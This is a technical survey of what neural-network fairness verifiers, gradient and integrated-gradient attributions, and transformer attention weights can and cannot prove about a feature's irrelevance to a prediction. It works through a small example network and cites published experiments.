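Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, prove unconditional irrelevance without a second copy of the network. Their tool, Libra, works out which inputs lead to each label, then checks whether the inputs for different labels overlap when the sensitive feature is ignored. For example, suppose a bank's network denies loans above 10,000 to people over 60 and approves all others. If age is ignored, loans are denied above 10,000 and approved at any amount. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so at those amounts people who differ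 only in age can get different answers.

Doing this exactly would require examining every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, so Libra first divides the inputs into pieces in which most ReLUs are known to be on or off. It never divides along the sensitive feature, because each piece must contain all of that feature's values. Urban and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a small constructed network with four hidden units and two inputs, the amount requested and age, which is the sensitive feature. Both inputs are scaled from 0 to 1. They allow at most two undecided ReLUs per piece and no piece narrower than 0.25. The amounts from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75 each form an acceptable piece. The amounts from 0.75 to 1 still have too many undecided ReLUs, and the width limit rules out another split, so the analysis leaves them out.

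In this example, Libra proves that age never matters for amounts below 0.54, which make up 54% of the input space. It finds bias in another 21%, where amounts are between 0.54 and 0.75 and age can matter. It gives no answer for the remaining 25%, but a larger budget would shrink that part. The percentages measure volume, so if most applicants ask for amounts around 0.6, the share of people affected is much higher than 21%.

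Khedr and Shoukry trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each (30 for the German data) on the real datasets Adult (income), German (credit), Compas (criminal risk) and Law School. They divided each input space into parts by the values of its categorical features and measured the share of parts for which the verifier found no two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute and get different labels. They then retrained the networks with a penalty for unfairness.

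| Data | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, with penalty | Certified parts, ordinary training | Certified parts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| Compas | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

Only the retrained Compas network has a proof that the attribute never changes a decision. The other three have proofs for some combinations of categories and counterexamples in the rest. A single counterexample disqualifies a whole part, however few people belong to it, so the low figures for ordinary training don't mean that 98% of the people in the Adult data would get a different answer if the attribute changed.

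The penalty is an upper limit on how far the outputs for two inputs can differ. Khedr and Shoukry define it over all pairs of inputs, whether or not the people are similar, so it can reach zero only if the network gives everyone the same output. The proof therefore has to come from the verifier after training. A constant network would also pass that test, so they report how often each network decides positively. For the Adult network, this rate fell only from 20.80% to 18.13%, so the network had not become constant.

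Checking fairness only around known people can be badly misleading. In another experiment on the Adult data, Khedr and Shoukry also counted two people as similar if their numerical features differed by up to a distance δ. At δ = 0.03, they certified fairness around 100% of the training data but in only 65.98% of the input space. This figure is hard to compare with those for other distances. A larger δ only adds pairs that could violate fairness, so a single network's certified share should not rise with δ. The reported share of the input space rises from 6.56% at δ = 0.02 to 65.98% at δ = 0.03, so something besides δ must have changed.

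Even a complete proof of irrelevance covers only the input column, not the trait it records. Urban and colleagues point out that a network can use a ZIP code as a stand-in for race, and Khedr and Shoukry warn that dropping sensitive attributes does not remove discrimination for the same reason. In the example network, suppose that d records membership of a group, c equals d for everyone in the population, and a is 0 for everyone. The network then returns c, so it gives label 1 to every member of the group and to nobody else, although d is unconditionally irrelevant.

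Group fairness compares such rates directly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives an example property that requires the probability of a high-income prediction to differ by at most 0.1 between men and women. Its method estimates the probabilities from sampled inputs, about 2,850 in one illustration, and guarantees that the estimates are close to the true values with high probability. A network can pass this test even if everyone's prediction depends on the group attribute. For example, if d is the group attribute, the label could be 1 exactly when the binary inputs a and d differ. If a is 1 for half the people in each group, both groups get label 1 half the time, even though changing d changes every decision.

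### Near the decision boundary

A claim about labels can fail because of a negligible effect on the score. If we add 0.001·d to the example network's original score, the input (0, 1, 0.4995, 0) has score 0.4995 and label 0. Changing d to 1 raises the score to 0.5005 and changes the label to 1. Any feature that affects the score at all can change the label for inputs close enough to the threshold, and a "for all" claim covers those inputs if they are in the domain. This is one reason to expect low certified shares after ordinary training.

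The problem gets worse when the claim also covers small differences in other features. Suppose any two inputs within a distance ε of each other must have the same label. One can move from any input to any other in steps shorter than ε, and the label must stay the same at each step. As Boetius and Leue observe, a network can therefore satisfy this requirement only by giving every input the same label.

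Dividing the inputs by category means the network need not be constant overall, but any two inputs with different labels within one combination of categories still make the property fail. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) criticise Khedr and Shoukry's method for this in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. When Khedr and Shoukry allowed small numerical differences between similar people, they still certified 100% of the parts for a retrained Adult network, at an accuracy of 82.34%. If the numerical features could range over their full intervals, that network's decisions cannot depend on age or working hours. On the German data, increasing the penalty's weight raised the certified share from 8.64% to 98.76% and lowered accuracy from 74.33% to 72.6%. Reaching 100% reduced accuracy to 66.33%.

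Athavale and colleagues propose to exempt pairs about which the network is unsure. They measure its confidence by the highest class probability from the softmax, a function that turns class scores z1, …, zn into probabilities e^(zi) / (e^(z1) + … + e^(zn)). Their property requires that

if x and x′ are similar and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ have the same class.

With two classes, the confidence at the decision boundary is 0.5, so any κ above 0.5 exempts pairs close enough to the boundary. Suppose a protected attribute can shift the difference between the two class scores by at most 0.4. It can change the class only where that difference is at most 0.4, which means a confidence of at most 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.599. The property then holds for κ = 0.6, although the attribute is not unconditionally irrelevant.

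To prove such properties, Athavale and colleagues run two copies of the network in the verifier Marabou and replace the softmax, which existing verifiers could not handle, with linear bounds. They also search for the lowest κ at which a proof succeeds, so the result is a number rather than only a yes or no. A low κ is informative, but a κ near 1 guarantees little because it covers only predictions about which the network is almost certain. The guarantee then excludes borderline applicants, for whom a small effect of the attribute is most likely to decide the outcome.

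## What gradients and integrated gradients establish

A verifier can run out of time on a large network, but a gradient takes only one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Many heat maps are therefore built from gradients. The input gradient of a score F at an input x lists the score's partial derivatives,

∇F(x) = (∂F/∂x1, …, ∂F/∂xn).

One backward pass computes all n of these rates of change. The methods differentiate the score rather than the label because the label is constant except for jumps at the decision boundary, so its derivative is zero at almost every input.

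At (1, 1, 0, 0), the example network's first hidden unit receives 1, and its second receives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Near this input, the score is therefore a + b − 1, and the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0). The entries for c and d are both zero, so the gradient does not distinguish between them.

### Non-zero and zero derivatives

If a feature has a non-zero derivative at some input, a small enough change to that feature alone must change the score, so the feature can't be irrelevant to the score. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the label. At (0.6, 1, 1, 0) the gradient is (0, 1, 1, 0), so the derivative for c is 1, yet changing c cannot change the label there while a and b keep their values.

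A zero derivative at one input guarantees nothing about other inputs. The function x² has derivative zero at 0 but changes as soon as x moves. In a ReLU network, the score is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so a zero derivative stays zero throughout that linear region. In the example, the derivative with respect to c is zero wherever a + b > 1 and c < a, which is a third of the domain by volume. But the gradient at (1, 1, 0, 0) doesn't show where the linear region ends, and in a network with thousands of units it may end very close to the input.

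Even the proof from a non-zero derivative requires the derivative to exist. At (1, 1, 1, 0), the second unit receives exactly 0, where a ReLU has a kink, and common software sets the slope there to 0. The software therefore reports a derivative of 1 for a, which comes entirely from the first unit. But with b and c at 1, changing a alone leaves the score at 1. Inputs made of exact zeros and ones can hit such kinks much more easily than measurements with many decimals.

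### Saturation and the path from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the main complaint about plain gradients with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and has raised the score from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x:

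IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The baseline, such as a black image, represents the absence of a signal. In the saturated example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution score of 1. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues estimate takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

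They justify the method by axioms, two of which matter most here. Completeness requires the attribution scores to add up to the difference in output, F(x) − F(x′). Their Sensitivity(b) axiom requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. Two further axioms require that networks computing the same function get equal scores, and that the scores for a sum of networks equal the sum of their scores. A 2004 theorem of Friedman shows that the only methods satisfying all four are those that integrate along some path from baseline to input. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives interchangeable features equal scores.

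Sarpong and Commey caution that such uniqueness results assume a class of methods chosen in advance. The axioms also concern how to divide a difference between two outputs, whereas a claim that a feature is irrelevant concerns what happens when that feature changes.

### One input, three baselines

For the example network at (1, 1, 0, 0), the answer depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | a | b | c | d |
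|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

The path from (0, 0, 0, 0) runs through (α, α, 0, 0). The first unit switches on halfway, when 2α − 1 becomes positive, so a and b each have a derivative of 1 over half the path. The path from (0, 0, 1, 0) runs through (α, α, 1 − α, 0). In the first half, only the second unit is on, with derivative −1 for a and 1 for c. In the second half, only the first unit is on, with derivative 1 for both a and b. The two contributions to a cancel, and c gets −1/2 because it falls from 1 to 0.

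So the necessary feature a gets zero, and the locally redundant feature c does not.

The baseline (0, 0, 1, 0) is arguably a bad choice, because its score is 1 and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. With any baseline whose score is exactly 0, c gets zero, because c ≤ a holds along the whole path and the second unit never switches on. But the attributions then fail again to distinguish c from d. One such baseline, (0, 1, 0, 0), also gives zero to b, which is just as necessary as a. This is unavoidable because the factor (x_i − x′_i) gives zero to any feature that already has its baseline value, whatever the network does with it. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels always get zero.

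Integrated gradients can give a feature zero attribution even when every feature differs from its baseline value and changing that feature alone would change the output. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that x1 gets all the attribution because it is the smaller of the two all along the path. Yet lowering x2 from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

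The asymmetry between zero and non-zero derivatives therefore also holds for integrated gradients. By Sensitivity(b), the −1/2 for *c* proves that the score depends on *c* somewhere on the path, so *c* is not unconditionally irrelevant. The zero for *a* does not establish whether the score depends on *a*.

### What completeness adds

Completeness is easy to satisfy, even though it gives the impression that the whole prediction has been explained. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that even a flat map, with the same value for every pixel, becomes complete after rescaling. For the example input and the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0), the scores (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) are complete.

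Dropping the baseline from the axiom is worse because it leads to a contradiction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives the example of a network that outputs the same number, say 5, for every input. The network depends on no feature, so every score must be zero, but without a baseline the axiom requires the scores to add up to 5.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with one that follows an assumed causal graph of the features. Its proof of completeness holds for any such graph, right or wrong, so attributions that add up to the correct total are no evidence that the graph, or the path based on it, is right.

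Haddad and colleagues propose a stricter test. They mask many parts of an image and ask that the scores of the visible pixels add up to the model's response to each masked version. They also say that exact agreement is often impossible, and the example network shows why one number per feature cannot represent a joint effect exactly. With all other features at 0, the network's score is 0 if only a or only b is 1, but 1 if both are. The attribution scores of a and b would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1. Their method therefore only minimises the mismatch.

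### Different models with the same scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes such examples into a theorem about complete and linear methods. In the paper, a method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

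The idea behind the proof already works with a single feature t. Let its present value be 0.5 and its baseline 0. Completeness fixes the attribution score at F(0.5) − F(0), so the model can do anything elsewhere:

| F(t) for t between 0 and 0.6 | Attribution score | Gradient at 0.5 | Effect of raising t slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5 | 1 | score rises |
| 1.25t up to t = 0.4, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
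| 1.5t up to t = 0.4, then 1 − t | 0.5 | −1 | score falls |
| distance of t from 0.25 | 0 | 1 | score rises |

The first three models get the same score but behave in opposite ways around the input. The last model gets a score of zero, even though any small change in t changes its output.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution scores and wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows when one feature stays within δ of its current value and the others are fixed. It assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline puts some weight outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave as required near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions.

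Under these assumptions, one can take a model with either behaviour and bend it outside the range until its attribution score equals any chosen number. So there is a rising model and a falling model with identical scores. If the user answers "falling" with probability p on seeing those scores, the answer is right with probability p for the falling model and 1 − p for the rising one. Hence

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

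where the two terms are the worst-case chances of a right answer over all models with each behaviour. A coin flip reaches 1 as well.

The claim that a single feature is free alone within a small range is very weak. Scores that cannot confirm it also cannot confirm that a whole region is free, or that a feature never matters. Yet people do draw such conclusions from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to show that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

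### What the theorem leaves standing

A worst-case result over all rich models may cover many that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection in two ways, first by considering the simple models kxⁿ − x, with k drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable baselines, the attribution score and the slope differ in sign in between 25% and 50% of these models.

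They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs, moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. The two tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular data, as did two related local methods, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input). On images, every method was near chance. However, the image test used ten single pixels per image, and the effect of one pixel may be too small for any method to rank reliably.

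The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the common methods recover exactly. It also does not rule out using a non-zero integrated gradient to refute the claim that a feature is unconditionally irrelevant, because that inference concerns the whole path, not the neighbourhood of the input.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they ignore the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients perfectly separate models that are nearly flat around an input from models that are not, if the neighbourhood is small enough. As stated, their proposition uses one radius for a whole class of models, which fails for a rich class. For any radius, some network is flat within half that radius of the input and steep beyond it, so its gradient at the input is zero, just as a constant network's is. The radius therefore has to depend on the network, and it cannot be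 determined from the gradient.

The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that violate its axioms. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, uses only comparisons between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The sum of the scores is therefore arbitrary, and the method is neither complete nor linear. The theorem doesn't apply to it, but this doesn't give the method a guarantee.

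*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features. Despite its similar name, this newer result differs from that of Bilodeau and colleagues, who hold the model fixed.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether moving a feature within an interval of length δ can ever push the output from 0 to ε, and the output's slope is known never to exceed L. If the output reaches ε somewhere, it stays above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. A random query then lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), or half that if the peak is at the edge of the interval. Any output above zero shows that the feature affects the output, so there are no false positives, and more queries can make a miss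 arbitrarily unlikely. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, a 5% change in their values, a 1% change in the output and L = 1, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Even then, getting zero from every query is only evidence of irrelevance.

### Maps that highlight the wrong region

Experimenters have also built data on which they know, or think they know, what the network uses. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, the earliest of three such studies. They pasted a picture of a dog into photographs of scenes and adjusted the dog's pixels until adding it left the class scores almost unchanged. In one example, the scores changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. A viewer can still see the dog, so an attribution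 map that highlights it would suggest that the network detects it too.

In over 80% of the images, most methods, including integrated gradients, gave the patch much more attribution than the scenery it covered. The exceptions were the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But the plain gradient did poorly in another test, which compared a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise scenes. Its attribution to the objects differed little between the two networks, although only the first network's task required them.

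The experiment compares only two ways of filling the same area, so the patch does not meet either of this report's definitions of irrelevance. Some of the dog's pixels may raise the score while others lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only positive attribution scores, so a method that correctly reported both effects could count as mistaken.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested plain gradients by retraining. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, trained one new network on only the top k% and another on only the bottom k%, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. The difference should be positive if large gradients mark the useful pixels. It was positive for a small network on SVHN (photographed house numbers). For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it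 was negative whenever k was below 40%, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

Adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs altered to fool them, gave positive differences on all four datasets. However, retraining measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, and the original network may have used different ones.

Shah and colleagues built images by stacking two blocks in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a fixed pattern that carried no information about the class. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction, yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

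Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage and treat it as a failure, which it is if the gradient is meant to explain the present prediction. But a digit could have appeared in the other block, and a network that must react to digits there can be expected to be sensitive to those pixels. Their theorem for a simplified version supports this reading. In an idealised, infinitely wide network, the gradient is equally large on every block that carries the signal in some image, and exactly zero on blocks that never do. The gradient in that network therefore separates features like c, which matter in other inputs, from features like d, which never matter, though it fails to do so in the example network at (1, 1, 0, 0).

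Newer tests use data with exact rules. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) introduced datasets whose labels follow from AND, OR and XOR gates, with extra inputs that don't affect the labels. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extended this to 21 datasets, 14 methods and 404,880 trained networks, including those retrained to check the maps. The 14 methods did not include the plain gradient.

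For networks with perfect accuracy, Schwenke and Atzmueller counted how often an input that the rule required scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. This happened in 24.6% of samples for integrated gradients, the best method on this measure, and in 52.6% for GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM and the worst. These figures use, for each method, the treatment of negative scores that gave the fewest errors. Every method had difficulty with XOR gates, where the effect of one input depends entirely on the others.

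Some of these errors may arise because an attribution method works on the network's numerical score rather than on the label. As Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge, a network can get every label right while its score still shifts slightly with an irrelevant input. The method will register that shift, which is not a mistake about the score, but the resulting map can mislead a reader who takes it as an explanation of the label.

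### Gradients as cheap hypotheses

Gradients can be useful without being proofs. In Yang and Kim's tests for false alarms, the method that needed the least computation performed nearly the best, and integrated gradients made the fewest ranking errors in the 2025 comparison. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that many practical tasks resemble combinations of AND and OR, with XOR the exception, which would explain why heat maps often find the right object. Sundararajan and colleagues present their method as a tool for debugging networks and extracting rules, and a developer who gets a wrong hint while debugging can test it and discard it.

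Gradients also refute false claims of irrelevance efficiently, because each gradient tests all the features at once, whereas direct queries have to vary them separately. In the example network, the derivative for c is 1 wherever c is greater than a, which holds for half of all inputs. Gradients computed at ten random inputs will therefore include at least one non-zero entry for c with probability 1 − 1/1024, or about 99.9%. The entry for d will be zero every time. A verifier then needs to examine only the features whose entries were always zero.

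This works well because random inputs often put the example's switch in the position where c matters. If c mattered only when fifty other features took particular values, random inputs would almost never reveal its effect. Gradients can shorten the list of candidates for a proof, but the remaining candidates are still hypotheses.

### From a derivative at a point to a proof over a box

What a zero gradient lacks is coverage of other inputs, and interval arithmetic can supply it. Let a box be a domain in which each feature has its own range. If x and x′ are two inputs in the box that differ only in a region R, the straight line between them stays in the box, and completeness with x as the baseline gives

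F(x′) − F(x) = Σ_{i in R} (x′_i − x_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x + α(x′ − x)) dα.

If the derivatives for all features in R are zero throughout the box, the right-hand side is zero. The score then does not depend on R anywhere in the box, so R is unconditionally irrelevant there to the score and therefore to the label.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the gradient by replacing every number in the forward and backward passes with a range. The resulting lower and upper limits hold at every input in the box. According to *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), this takes at most four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

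In the example, the second unit is off throughout the box where each feature moves by at most 0.2 from (1, 1, 0, 0), so its slope there is 0. The derivative with respect to c is that slope times a weight of 1, so it is also 0, which proves that c is irrelevant in the box. Over the full domain, the second unit's input ranges from −1 to 1 and its slope can be 0 or 1. The derivative is then only bounded between 0 and 1, so the proof correctly fails, since c is relevant over the full domain.

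The same calculation can prove a conditional claim if some features are fixed at a single value. With b and c held at 1, both units are on for every a strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative of the score with respect to a is 1 − 1 = 0. The score is therefore constant between the endpoints and, by continuity, at the endpoints too. Computing a range for the score instead shows only that the label stays the same here, and only after splitting the range of a.

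The bounds can also be too loose. Two identical units with opposite output weights always cancel, but if their ReLUs could be either active or inactive, interval arithmetic treats their slopes as independent and allows the difference between them to be anything from −1 to 1. In deep networks, these ranges multiply from layer to layer.

A trained network is also unlikely to have a bound of exactly zero, since that usually requires every path from the feature to pass through a unit that is off in the whole box, but a small bound is still useful. If the derivative of the score with respect to each feature i in R stays between −L_i and L_i, and the feature's range has width w_i, changing R can move the score by at most the sum of all L_i·w_i. When this sum is below the tolerance δ, R is irrelevant to the score up to that tolerance. When the lowest score in the box with R at its present values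 exceeds the threshold by more than the sum, no change to R can alter the label anywhere in the box.

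## What attention weights establish

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it makes a prediction, so getting them doesn't require the extra pass back through the network that a gradient does. They also resemble an explanation, since they give each token a share between 0 and 1 and the shares add up to 1.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each position in the text. At first, the list encodes only the token at that position. An attention head then lets position i take in information from other positions, in four steps:

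1. It multiplies the list at position i by a matrix to get a query, q_i.
2. It multiplies the list at each position j by two other matrices to get a key, k_j, and a value, v_j.
3. It scores each position by how well its key matches the query: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √D, where D is the length of the query.
4. It turns the scores into weights with a softmax, α_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_m e^(s_im), and outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j α_ij v_j.

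Training fixes the query and key matrices, but the queries and keys also depend on the input tokens. The head computes new attention weights for each input, so a map of those weights describes only that input.

### The example network as an attention head

An attention head can imitate the example network, which returns b when a is 1 and c when a is 0. In this head, the query is (a, 1 − a), b has the key (2.2, 0), c has the key (0, 2.2), and their values are b and c themselves. Ignoring the factor √D, the scores are 2.2 and 0 when a is 1. Since e^2.2 is about 9, b gets a weight of 0.9 and c gets 0.1. When a is 0, the weights are swapped. With the threshold at 1/2, this head gives the same labels as the example network for all 0/1 inputs.

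At (1, 1, 0, 0), the map shows 0.9 for b and 0.1 for c. The feature a has no weight because it acts only through the query, yet changing a alone changes the label. Similarly, in the question-answering models that Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation*, the question supplies the query and the weights cover only the passage, so a map of the weights leaves out the question.

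At (1, 1, 1, 0), b and c have equal values, and the weights make no difference:

0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.

Changing a to 0 swaps the two weights, so the map highlights c instead of b, but the score stays at 1. A large weight therefore doesn't show that the output depends on that weight.

A token with a large weight is not necessarily useful either. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that models which answer questions about images give certain patches high weights whatever word they are processing, even when the patches are unrelated to it. Removing these patches, known as attention sinks, did not significantly affect the quality of the answers. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that the sinks' value vectors are unusually small, so they add little to the weighted sum despite their large weights.

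### Why a small weight does not show irrelevance

A softmax weight is never zero, because the exponential of a finite attention score is never zero. Changing c at (1, 1, 0, 0) leaves the network's score at 1 in the original example but raises it from 0.9 to 1 in the attention version, although the label stays the same. Some models replace the softmax with a function that can return exact zeros, but a zero holds only for the present input, since a different query can make the weight positive.

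A single head is also a small part of the model. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer, which has 1,152 weights for each pair of positions. A token with a small weight in one head can have a large weight in another. Each layer adds a position's previous numbers to the output of its attention heads, so a token's information can stay at its own position without any attention weight.

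After the first layer, each position can hold information about other tokens as well as its own. An attention weight on position 7 in layer 10 therefore applies to information gathered there over nine layers, which may come mostly from other tokens. Consistent with this, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention weights tracked the importance of these intermediate representations better than the importance of the input tokens.

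A token can also change the output through the softmax's denominator, even if its value is zero. Suppose d joins b and c as a third token, with value 0 and score 2.3·d. At a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the output is

9 / (9 + 1 + e^(2.3·d)).

This is 9/11, or about 0.82, when d is 0. When d is 1, it is 9/20, or 0.45, and the label changes to 0. In both cases, d takes weight away from b but contributes nothing to the weighted sum, so multiplying each weight by the size of its value vector would give d a score of zero, which would be just as misleading.

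*VisiPruner* measured this kind of redistribution in a trained model. In one example, the experimenters removed the sink patches, which had a combined weight of 0.053. The weight on sink tokens in the text then rose by 0.051, so nearly all of it moved there. The answer can stay the same because both groups are sinks. If the weight had gone to tokens with large value vectors, the output could have changed considerably.

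A token's influence through its value can be separated from its influence through the attention weights. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) does this for whole heads rather than individual tokens. It runs the model once to record all attention weights, then switches off one head in a second run while every other head reuses the recorded weights, so any remaining effect must pass through the values. The results were similar to those of ordinary ablation, which also lets the weights change.

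### What masks guarantee

A mask specifies in advance which positions can attend to which others. It sets the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax, so the exponential is exactly 0 for every input and the forbidden position contributes nothing to the weighted sum or the denominator. This removes a path through the network, and a feature with no path to the output is unconditionally irrelevant to it.

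Language models that generate text normally use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Information therefore cannot flow from later positions to earlier ones, however many layers the model has. This makes token 11 unconditionally irrelevant to the output at position 10, though not necessarily to outputs at later positions. A causal mask gives no such guarantee for a classifier that reads its label from the last position, since that position can attend to the whole text.

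A sliding-window mask lets each position attend only to itself and the w − 1 positions before it. In a model with one attention layer, tokens before this window are therefore unconditionally irrelevant to that position's output. Additional layers weaken this guarantee. In a two-layer model with w = 3, position 10 cannot attend to position 6, so the attention weight between them is zero in both layers for every input. However, position 8 can attend to position 6 in the first layer, and position 10 can attend to position 8 in the second, so token 6 can still change the output at position 10.

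L layers with a window of w tokens reach back L(w − 1) positions. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, the reach is 131,040 positions. Most documents are shorter than that, so the mask guarantees nothing about them. Generating text extends the reach further, because each new token becomes an input to later predictions. A token that is now out of reach may have influenced a generated token that is still within reach. The guarantee covers the out-of-reach token only if the tokens in between are held fixed.

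A mask applied after the softmax can also leave some of d's influence in place. If a program sets d's weight to zero at that point without rescaling the other weights, d's score remains in the denominator. In the three-token example, the output would still fall from 0.82 to 0.45 when d changes from 0 to 1.

### Models that select tokens before predicting

Other models remove tokens outright. One part, the selector, reads the whole input and chooses a set of tokens, and another part, the predictor, sees only those. If g(x) is the set chosen for input x and h is the predictor, the label is

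f(x) = h(x_g(x)).

Jain and Wallace mention a 2016 model by Lei and colleagues as an example of this approach, and describe the selected inputs as "by construction responsible for model output". For a given selection, the deleted tokens cannot affect the output, because the predictor never receives them. But the selector receives them, so changing a deleted token can change the selection.

Suppose the selector in the example network passes on only b when a is 1 and only c when a is 0, and the predictor returns the value it receives. At (1, 1, 0, 0), the selection is {b}. If a changes to 0, the selector passes on c instead and the label changes to 0, so {b} is not a sufficient reason. If the selector always passes on a as well, the selection is {a, b}. Holding a and b fixed then guarantees the same selection and the same label, so {a, b} is a sufficient reason.

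For any such model, a selection is a sufficient reason if the selected tokens, held at their present values, make the selector choose them again whatever the other tokens are. A proof must therefore include the selector. Without that check, the selection can serve as a code. For example, a selector could process an entire film review, then pass on only "the" if the review is negative and only "a" if it is positive. The predictor could learn this code, and the explanation would show one meaningless word although the deleted words determined the label.

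### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Jain and Wallace tested attention as an explanation in text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by gradient and by how much the output changes when a word is left out. On the IMDb film reviews, the mean rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 for the BiLSTM, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

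In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained BiLSTM models while leaving everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the prediction. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01, and the difference they found was often close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. When the task was detecting diabetes from medical records, however, changing the weights for positive cases did change the predictions.

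A likely explanation is that the values at many positions were similar, since each position in a BiLSTM can hold information from the whole text. Moving weight between these positions would then change the output little, as in the example with equal values. The experiment shows that the output is often insensitive to the weights, but not which words the output depends on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no actual network had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, without using the layers that compute attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation is not false just because another exists. They trained complete adversarial networks to match an ordinary network's predictions while using very different attention weights. They also tested whether attention weights would help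 a small model that processes each word in isolation.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Data | Ordinary network | Equal weights for all positions | Adversarial network | Small model with ordinary network's weights | Small model with adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
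| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
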